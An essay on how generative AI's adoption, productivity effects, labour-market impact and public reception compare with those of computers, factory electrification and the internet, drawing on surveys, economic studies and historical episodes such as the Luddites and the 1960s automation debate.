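The early users of AI at work in the United States closely resemble the early users of computers forty years before. The table uses figures from Bick and colleagues to compare the share of workers in each group who used a computer in 1984 with the share who used generative AI in late 2024. The AI figures are from the 2025 draft, before the correction.

| Group of workers | Computer, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
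|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 20% | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree | 43% | 36% |
| Graduate degree | 42% | 41% |
| Aged 18–29 | 25% | 29% |
| Aged 30–39 | 30% | 31% |
| Aged 40–49 | 25% | 31% |
| Aged 50–64 | 19% | 18% |
| Men | 22% | 29% |
| Women | 30% | 24% |

The exception is sex, since women were ahead in using computers but men were ahead in using AI. Secretaries and other office staff, who were mostly women, were among the first to get computers. Men led in AI partly because it was most common in management and technical jobs. AI use was also spread more evenly across occupations than computer use had been. In the interview with the Harvard Gazette, Deming put AI use at 22% even among blue-collar workers.

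European data show a different pattern for education. In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) looked for the year when each country's rate of internet use was within five percentage points of its rate of generative AI use in 2025, then compared the gaps between the most and least educated people in those two years. In Hungary, for example, 30% of people aged 16 to 74 used AI in 2025, and 28% had used the internet in 2004. In 2004, 68% of people with higher education used the internet, compared with 13% of those who had not completed upper secondary school, a gap of about 55 points. For AI, the shares were 45% and 22%, a gap of 23 points.

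The gap in percentage points was smaller for AI in fifteen of the sixteen countries that could be matched in this way. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. Part of the difference arises because Europeans are better educated than they were twenty years ago, so the same overall rate can come from different rates within each group. When Watanabe used matching methods that take some account of this, AI's advantage shrank to 10 or 11 points, in only seven or eight countries. Another part may come from teenagers, who use AI heavily and count as less educated until they finish school. But among people aged 25 to 54, the gap was still smaller for AI in all twelve countries with data.

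The result is much less secure when the gap is measured as a ratio. Highly educated people were typically 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet, but the difference is no longer statistically significant without the five countries matched to the first year of their internet data. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In Malta, the gap fell from 63 percentage points for the internet to 57 for AI, while the ratio rose from 3.2 to 4.8, because both groups used AI less than they had used the internet.

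The sixteen countries are also not typical of Europe, since most are in the south and east. Watanabe could not match Germany, France, Sweden and most other countries where the internet spread early, because when the surveys began, the internet was already more common there than AI is now.

The American and European findings are compatible. Bick and colleagues compared AI with the computer at work. The overall rates were nearly equal, at 25% and 27%, so they too were in effect comparing the two at a similar level of use. Office jobs went mostly to educated people in 1984 and still do. Watanabe compared AI with the internet in the whole population. In 2004, many less educated people could not afford a computer and a connection, but most of them, or their children, now own a phone that can run a chatbot. This may explain the smaller education gap, though Watanabe did not test it.

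South Korea seems to have adopted AI unusually fast. Economists at the Bank of Korea surveyed about 5,500 workers online in May and June 2025, and 51.8% of them had used generative AI for work. *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects* (Kim, Oh and Suh, 2025) describes this as nearly double the American rate and eight times the rate of internet adoption when the internet became commercially available in the early 1990s. The users were mostly the same kinds of people as elsewhere. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than workers in their fifties with similar jobs, education and income, and that graduates of four-year colleges were 13 points more likely to use it than people with only a high school education.

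The comparison with the United States exaggerates Korea's lead. The 51.8% includes everyone who had ever used AI for work, while the American figure counts people who said they use it and dates from 2024. Use in the previous week is a better measure. It was 37.4% in Korea in mid-2025, and in the United States it rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Korea was probably ahead in 2025, but only by a few percentage points, a lead of perhaps a year.

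The comparison with the internet is even less informative. It compares AI use two and a half years after ChatGPT's release with internet use at the internet's debut, when hardly anyone could have been using it. *South Korean workers embrace AI, prepare for wider spread, survey finds* (Yoo, 2025), an article in the trade publication MLex, turns the ratio between the two shares into a speed, reporting that AI is spreading at roughly eight times the internet's pace. But an eightfold difference in share does not imply an eightfold difference in speed, because a single technology's share can grow that much in a few years. On the logistic curve for hybrid corn in Iowa, the share of land planted with the new seed went from 6.5%, about an eighth of AI's 51.8%, to 52% in 2.7 years.

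## Does rapid use bring rapid economic change?

A technology can be in wide use for years before it changes the economy much. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity (output relative to the labour, or the labour and equipment, used) did not surge until the 1920s. Computers were on millions of desks in the 1980s, but economists could not find their effect in the national figures. AI looks similar so far. Most firms use it, but about nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. It is harder to say whether the delay will be as long this time, because an AI system can do some of the work of reorganising a firm around it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

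### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work, reports that around 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. An observer at the time could reasonably have thought electricity overrated.

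*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) used the reports of engineers and factory owners to reconstruct what happened on the factory floor. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could get its power from a distant dam, but the work inside did not change.

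From the 1890s, some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 such motors. A department could shut down without stopping the others, and factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

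The last step was to put a motor on each machine. These motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group. But owners could now place machines in the order the work was done, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. New buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer carried the shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of output rising by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, though owners with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them.

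The table shows how late the gains appeared in manufacturing as a whole. The productivity figures are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory drive | under 5% | 25% | about half | 78% |
| Output per hour of work | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Factory output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before it began to rise. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work.

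### Why the gains came late

Electricity stayed expensive for a long time. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Many owners also added group motors to their factories but kept the shafts and belts, so they paid for new equipment without saving on the old.

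Part of the delay is arithmetic. Suppose a new method halves the cost of making something, and a share s of production has switched to it. The average cost is then 1 − s/2 of its old level, and productivity grows at this rate:

productivity growth = (growth of s per year) / (2 − s)

If s follows a logistic curve up to 100%, it grows fastest at 50%. But the divisor shrinks as s rises, so productivity growth peaks a little later, when about 59% of production has switched. David notes that a cost-saving technology generally affects productivity growth most only after the halfway mark, which factory electrification reached around 1920.

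David also found that the surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of motors that drove individual machines. The association doesn't establish how much of the surge the motors caused, because factories were also mechanising materials handling in that decade. The two changes were connected, though, since overhead cranes needed the space the shafts had occupied.

### Computers everywhere but in the statistics

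In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July. The mismatch between computer use and productivity growth became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox, and it worsened before it eased. In American business, output per hour grew by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1% between 1950 and 1972.

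Economists had three kinds of explanation: the statistics might have omitted the benefits, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the benefits might have needed a long reorganisation first. David favoured the third but did not dismiss the first. Many firms used new personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, which resembles adding electric motors to a factory but keeping its shafts. Writing a business letter now involved company templates, file servers, backups and someone to fix the machine. Customers noticed the improvement when airlines ran 24-hour reservation desks, but the output figures did not include it.

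Computers were also still a small part of the economy's equipment. They provided 4.9% of the services of all business equipment in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, so when Solow was writing, computerisation was about as advanced as factory electrification had been in the first years of the century. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, to around 2% a year by the time David wrote. But David warned against using the history of electricity to predict when the computer's effects would arrive. The computer's path would depend on private and public decisions not yet made, and the close match between some of the growth rates might be a coincidence.

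### Investment that nobody counts

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled part of this argument as the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train people, redesign jobs and reorganise its records. This work is an investment, like building a warehouse, but the national accounts don't count most of it as one. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, like a J.

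A hypothetical firm employs 100 people, each of whom produces $100,000 of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop producing goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. Their work that year is worth the $1 million of output the firm loses. Afterwards the ten return to production, and each of the 100 employees produces $115,000 of goods a year.

| | Before | Year of reorganisation | After |
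|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Uncounted investment | – | $1.0 million | – |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per worker, counting the investment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

The statistics show a 10% fall and then a 28% rise, although the firm's full output never fell and later rose by 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock-market valuations to estimate the hidden investment that went with computers and software. With that investment counted, American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

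The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse for low productivity. If the ten people had wasted their year, the first two columns of measured output would look the same. Low productivity after a large investment in AI is therefore no evidence that a boom is coming, and anyone who expects a boom needs other evidence that the investment is worth something.

### What firms and workers report about AI

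Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives in their four-country survey how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. These figures appear to include the 31% of firms that do not use AI. If so, the 11% that reported an effect on productivity are still only about a sixth of the firms that use AI (11/69).

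The executives expected more from the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%. The executives' forecast amounts to less than half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, far below the rate in the 1920s. But the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of them could have had much experience with the coding agents described below.

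Workers can save time without their firm producing any more. In a mid-2025 Bank of Korea survey, Suh and Oh found that working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users saved hardly any time. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

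Workers who saved more time did not report larger increases in output; the correlation was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the gain as leisure at work. Someone who finishes a 40-hour week's work in 38.5 hours and spends the rest reading the news is better off, but the firm still pays for 40 hours and its measured productivity has not changed. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. The correlation could also be zero if everyone's output rose by the same amount, and people are poor judges of how much more they produce with AI than they would without it.

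### What slow change would look like on payrolls

AI's effect on employment depends on how quickly firms can sell more when their costs fall. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to handle its customers' questions, and AI reduces that to 95. If the company can immediately attract about 5% more customers, it still needs 100 hours. If new customers take years to arrive, the company needs fewer workers in the meantime.

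Esposito and Zhang built a model of the whole economy around this delay. In it, firms give a task to AI when the computing power and the human time spent checking cost less than having a person do the task. They then make AI's use of computing power 50% more efficient and reduce the effort of starting a new project by 25%. The table shows the effect on hired hours, the hours that employers pay for.

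| Assumption | Largest fall in hired hours | Back to normal after |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, firms can expand at once | 0.07% | about 4 years |
| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 4.6% | about 3 years |
| Gain spread over seven years, firms expand slowly | 0.23% | about 7 years |

When the gain arrives gradually, firms are already expanding by the time most of the labour savings appear, so the effects on employment nearly cancel out. In an economy with 160 million jobs, a fall of 0.23% is about 370,000 jobs.

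The model probably understates how severe a sudden change would be, because it lets wages adjust freely. In the second case, they fall by 9% at once. Real employers rarely cut pay that much, so they would probably cut more jobs instead. The long-run result also depends on how people use higher incomes. After 15 years, hours are 0.3% above normal in the main version, but about 0.5% below normal if people choose more leisure.

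To test the model, Esposito and Zhang used government data on workplaces in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Total employment showed no sudden break as large as the one in the second case. Workplaces in industries more exposed to language models did not clearly lose more jobs. A standard step up in exposure was associated with an extra loss of 1.1% of 2019 employment, but the margin of error runs from a gain of about 2.6% to a loss of about 4.8%. The data are therefore evidence against a large, sudden effect, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that they can't use them to tell the slow version from no effect.

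### Young workers in exposed jobs

Industry totals can hide changes in who gets hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in a 2025 study, summarised by Esposito and Zhang, that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it. The data company Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with online career profiles and put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers by August 2026, and 7% for workers of all ages. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations were 29% below those in the least exposed.

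In Danish administrative records, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption, and could rule out one larger than 2%. Both findings can be right. An employer can stop hiring graduates without changing the hours of existing staff, and Denmark may also differ from the United States.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI caused the whole American gap. Payroll in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models, began to fall from its peak in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and rising interest rates may explain part of the gap, but neither explains very well why it continued to widen in 2026 or why it is wider where AI replaces work. AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the 20% figure is better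 read as an upper estimate of its effect.

### Must AI be as slow as electricity?

In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The slides draw on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist, and both think that people and institutions set the pace. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects the idea that a technology's effects follow from what it can do. It notes that AI companions surprised most observers, while many widely predicted harms, such as election manipulation, did not materialise. These examples support the point, but unpredictability is also a reason to doubt a confident forecast of slow change.

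Programming is a good test because few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe it and many other kinds of office work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up execution, but they argue that better AI alone won't automate deciding or delivering. Suppose a ten-week project takes three weeks to decide what to build, four to write the program, and three to test it with customers and release it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the project still takes more than six weeks. Similarly, cheaper power could save a factory owner very little while power was a small part of the cost.

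Factory owners did eventually get large gains from electricity, by reorganising the rest of the factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. People who expect faster change often add that AI can do its own integration work. Engineers spent decades learning how to arrange a factory around electric motors, while an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records. If AI also speeds up AI research, the next model may arrive before firms have finished adapting to the last.

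The argument about integration has become much stronger since the end of 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). As of late 2026, they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This matters well beyond programming, because most of the potential uses that Eloundou and colleagues identified depended on additional software, and agents can now write much of it.

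Better models can't remove every obstacle, however, such as the rules on who may see the confidential records that medical secretaries handle. Faster research helps most where the obstacle is unreliability. If staff spend half an hour checking work that AI does in a minute, a model that makes fewer mistakes saves most of the half hour. Faster research helps much less where a hospital or court requires a person to take responsibility. Change should therefore come quickest in work that is easy to check and needs nobody's permission.

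AI researchers seem to forecast a long delay between capable machines and full automation, but the gap reflects the wording of the survey questions more than the expected speed of adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and states that the later date also requires economic deployment. However, both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The answers date from 2023, when the forecast for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

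Narayanan and Kapoor think there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of ability. The evidence does count against immediate layoffs, but it is too early to say more. Esposito and Zhang's payroll data end in March 2026, about three months after coding agents began to work well. If institutions delay the effects of new abilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, those effects would take much longer than three months to appear.

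New firms may be the quickest way around the delay, because they have no old routines to replace. Similarly, some of the first factories to use group motors were new buildings designed for them. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10 to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can help most with starting a firm. In the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of American workers on payrolls by 1998. Computers don't account for all of that share, since new firms take over some employment in any period. Even after those twenty years, most employees still worked for firms founded before 1978.

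## How did the public receive earlier technologies, and how is it receiving AI?

Far more Americans are concerned about AI than excited about it, and 71% expect it to leave the country with fewer jobs, although most executives report that it has not yet changed how many people they employ. Americans were much warmer towards the internet in the late 1990s, when about as many of them were online as use chatbots today. Other technologies met more resistance than the internet did, and some of their critics turned out to be right. English textile workers broke machines in 1811, New York's mayor ordered electric wires down in 1889, and prominent American scientists and economists predicted in 1964 that machines would make much human labour unnecessary.

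### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, usually at night, and signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the attacks, earned their living on the stocking frame, a machine then more than two hundred years old. The modern use of "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology hardly fits them. Their complaint was about wages and work. Some employers had cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cloth that they cut up into cheap stockings, which soon fell apart. The knitters broke those employers' frames and often spared the frames of employers who paid the old rates.

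In Yorkshire, workers did object to the machines themselves. Croppers had a skilled, well-paid trade finishing woollen cloth, which meant raising its surface and trimming it level with heavy hand shears. Gig mills could raise the surface and shearing frames could trim it, and both took much less skill to operate. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked a mill at Rawfolds that used shearing frames, but failed to get in. Later that month, gunmen killed William Horsfall, who owned another mill. Lancashire weavers attacked power looms the same spring, when war had cut exports and food was expensive.

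The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the textile districts, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. The Nottinghamshire knitters won higher pay rates from some employers for a while, but the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate their trade.

The croppers fared worse. In a petition to Parliament in 1817, they counted 1,462 mechanical shears in Yorkshire, up from 100 in 1806. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate, and the cloth trade was depressed after the war. But hand cropping died out, so the croppers were right that machines threatened their jobs, even though machines eventually made the country much richer.

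### Electric light and current

The first electric street lamps were blindingly bright arc lamps, and in 1878 Robert Louis Stevenson called the new light "a lamp for a nightmare". Edison's softer indoor bulb was more popular. About 3,000 people came to see it at his laboratory on New Year's Eve 1879. The Chicago world's fair of 1893, which used alternating current for its night lighting, sold more than 20 million tickets.

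People had good reason to fear electric wires. Companies in New York strung high-voltage lighting cables, often poorly insulated, on the same poles as telegraph and telephone lines. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a busy Manhattan street and died in front of a crowd. The mayor ordered the removal of unsafe wires. The lighting companies obtained an injunction, but a court lifted it in December. City crews then cut down the wires, and some streets went back to gas lighting for a time.

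Edison joined in the alarm. "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents," he wrote that November. He was right that high-voltage overhead wires were dangerous, but he also stood to gain from a ban, since he sold direct current through underground cables and his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. Cities gradually moved wires underground, and in 1897 insurers and engineers agreed on a national code for safe wiring. Alternating current still became the standard, because it could carry power much further. Nobody polled the public, so the extent of the fear is unknown. The fear probably did little to slow the spread of electricity, since most households without it had no line nearby or could not afford the wiring.

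### Automation in the 1960s

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned the union leader Walter Reuther in a 1949 letter that automatic factories would cause severe unemployment. By the early 1960s this view was common. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computer-controlled machines would need less and less human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income.

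Congress set up a commission on automation later that year. It reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work as a whole, and blamed the unemployment of the early 1960s mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.8% in 1966 while automation continued, which supported the commission's view. The commission still recommended public jobs and a minimum income for people whom the economy left behind.

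Some workers gained more by bargaining over new machines than the Luddites had gained by breaking them. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed the income of registered members. Containers later eliminated most of the old dock work, as the union had expected.

### The internet in the 1990s

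Investors were too optimistic about the internet at first. The Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies, rose from about 1,000 in mid-1995 to over 5,000 in March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. Sceptics were wrong too. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll ridiculed the idea that people would read newspapers or shop online, and Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

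Online pornography caused the most alarm. In July 1995 Time magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover, relying on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported that 83.5% of the pictures in certain online discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon pointed out that most of his material came from private adult bulletin boards, which were not part of the internet, and that by his own figures pornographic images made up less than 1% of messages in the discussion groups. The Senate had already voted 84 to 16 to ban indecent material from places online where children could see it. The ban became law in February 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in June 1997.

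The public was less alarmed than the Senate. Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995) reports a telephone survey of 3,603 adults that May and June, while the Senate was debating the ban. In the survey, 52% supported a law against pornography on computer networks and 41% opposed one. Most respondents (64%) liked computers and technology, while 4% disliked them and 24% had mixed feelings. Half worried at least somewhat that computers were invading their privacy, but Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995) shows that people already online (44%) worried a little less than others (51%). Many had no view of the internet itself, since 42% had never heard of it or weren't sure what it was.

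### Did Americans welcome the internet more than AI?

Better evidence of how the public received the internet comes from 1999. In its *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), Pew Research Center asked half of its sample whether the internet had been "a change for the better, a change for the worse" or had not made much difference. Later that year, National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School polled 1,506 adults. Altman, Benson and colleagues (2001) report the results in *Whom to Protect And How*.

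*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American attitudes to AI. It includes only surveys that chose people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one poll that anyone could join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

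The table shows three of Roser's five surveys, another by Pew from February 2026, and the two polls from 1999. The remaining answers were neutral or undecided.

| What people judged | Date | Sample | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet: a change for the better or worse | Apr–May 1999 | 789 | 69% | 18% |
| Internet: making life better or worse | Nov–Dec 1999 | 1,506 | 68% | 14% |
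| AI: impact on society over the next 20 years | Feb 2026 | 5,119 | 16% | 40% |
| AI: more good or more harm in daily life | Mar 2026 | 1,397 | 34% | 55% |
| AI: more good or more harm | May 2026 | 3,270 | 9% | 39% |
| AI: more excited or more concerned | June 2026 | 3,488 | 9% | 52% |
| Computers: more or fewer jobs | Nov–Dec 1999 | 1,506 | 43% | 32% |
| AI: more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years | June 2026 | 3,488 | 5% | 71% |

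The survey questions about the internet and AI differ. In 1999 people judged what the internet had done so far, while the questions about AI mostly concern the future, where imagined disasters count as much as actual benefits. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel", and 37% chose the option of being equally excited and concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% chose a similar middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. With so many people choosing the middle, few were left to give a favourable answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) offered no middle answer, and its favourable share was higher, at 34%, but so was its unfavourable share.

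The two questions about jobs are the most alike, since both let people choose more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference. Even if everyone who answered "not much difference" or "not sure" about AI had said "more jobs", only 29% would have expected more jobs. But people answered the earlier question during a boom, with unemployment at about 4%. The wording also matters a good deal. Between 1983 and 2003 the National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". GovAI's *Trend across time* describes a 2018 survey that repeated the statement with "automation and AI" instead. About as many people disagreed as in the earlier surveys, so AI did not provoke much more outright pessimism about jobs in 2018 than computers had. Agreement was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003, while the "don't know" share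 was 18 points higher, perhaps partly because people answered online rather than by telephone.

In early 2026, YouGov asked the same 2,177 people about several technologies, which avoided differences in wording between polls. Of these people, 77% said computers had been good for society, 65% said the same of the internet, and 29% said the same of AI, while 43% said AI had been bad for society. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and people had had thirty years to get used to the internet. But the gap is wide, and the internet's 65% is close to what pollsters found in 1999.

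Americans seem to have received AI less favourably than the internet at a similar stage of adoption. In 1999, 54% of them went online, and in February 2026, 49% used chatbots. Views of the internet were 68% favourable and 14% unfavourable, compared with 34% and 55% for AI. Differences in question wording can't plausibly explain the whole gap, but the polls can't show exactly how much less favourable the reception of AI has been.

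People have become much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. *Enthusiasm and Concern* (Winner, 2000) reports that in 1999 some 87% of adults under 60 were not concerned that computers might eliminate their jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. On these figures, fear for one's own job has roughly doubled since 1999, while the share of people who expect fewer jobs overall has risen from 32% to 71%.

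The public can also lose enthusiasm for a technology it first welcomed. Center for the Digital Future's *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* reports that the share of people who thought technology was improving the world fell from 65% in 2000 to 56% in 2009, as privacy violations, scams and bullying spread. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the share of Americans aged 65 and over who thought the internet was mostly good for society fell from 78% to 64% in the four years to 2018.

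### Who is worried, and where

American concern about AI rose suddenly and then leveled off. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52% in summer 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. Over those last three years, the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so wider use has not made the public less concerned.

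Young adults are the exception to the flat trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Today 48% of people under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Young people have the most reason to worry about a weak market for first jobs. Younger people viewed the internet more favorably than older people did. In Pew's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters*, 75% of people under 50 thought it a change for the better in 1999, compared with 51% of those aged 65 and over.

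Democrats are also more concerned than Republicans, though both parties share the concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious.

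Americans are gloomier about AI than most other people. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries surveyed in the spring of 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Malay Mail (2026) reported that products and services that use AI excited 83% of respondents in China, 51% in the average country and 33% in the United States. However, Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China its respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that nearly as many people are nervous as excited, and that people are often both.

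### Two explanations of recurring alarm

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth describe three fears that people have had over the past two centuries: that machines would take their jobs, that working with machines would degrade them, and that technological progress was about to run out. The fear of permanent mass unemployment has so far been wrong, because new technology made people richer and created work that nobody had imagined. But the adjustment could be very hard, and during the Industrial Revolution it lasted for decades.

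AI provokes the first two fears but not the third, since 63% of Americans think it is advancing too quickly. Winner reports similar unease in 1999, when 56% of adults under 60 agreed that science and technology "make our way of life change too fast". The reassuring part of the history is that when earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others that machines could not do. If AI learned the new tasks as quickly as people did, workers might not recover even in the long run. An economic history of this kind also does not address the fear that AI could kill people.

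The psychologist Amy Orben offers a different explanation in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The paper opens with a 1941 study that classified more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, a panic begins when a new technology spreads among the young and adults connect it with their existing worries about them. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they reach a conclusion, another technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

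The pornography alarm fits this account well, except that Congress legislated before asking for research. It requested a study from the National Research Council in 1998, and by the time the report came out in 2002, the web had changed greatly. Worries about children and chatbots could easily follow the same pattern. But in Orben's cycle adults worry about the young, while with AI the young are at least as worried as their elders. It is also unusual for the makers of a technology to start the panic. Orben's account doesn't imply that the fears are false. Orben argues that research organised this way is too slow to find out whether they are.

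### People who use AI and worry about it

In February 2026, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, and in June about 52% of that age group were more concerned than excited about AI. Only 43% didn't use ChatGPT, so at least 9% of adults under 50 must have been both users and more concerned than excited. If use and concern were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 30% (0.57 × 0.52).

People can use AI without approving of it much, because they see the benefits in their own work and expect the harm to fall on everyone. In a Pew survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of adults said they hurt it. Asked about the next 20 years, 23% expect AI to be good for them personally, but only 16% expect it to be good for society. A graduate who believes AI is the reason there are so few jobs can still use a chatbot to write applications,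 since giving it up would not bring the jobs back. Basic use is also free, so people don't need a high opinion of AI to use it.

Social media seems to be in a similar position. In YouGov's survey, 35% thought it had been good for their own life and 26% thought it had been good for society. Early internet users were happier with the internet, though Americans did have complaints about computers. In the 1999 poll, 58% of Americans thought computers led people to spend less time with family and friends. But in *Americans Say Internet Makes Their Lives Better*, Moore reports that in February 2000, 72% of internet users thought the internet had improved their lives and 2% thought it had made them worse.

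### Warnings from the people who build it

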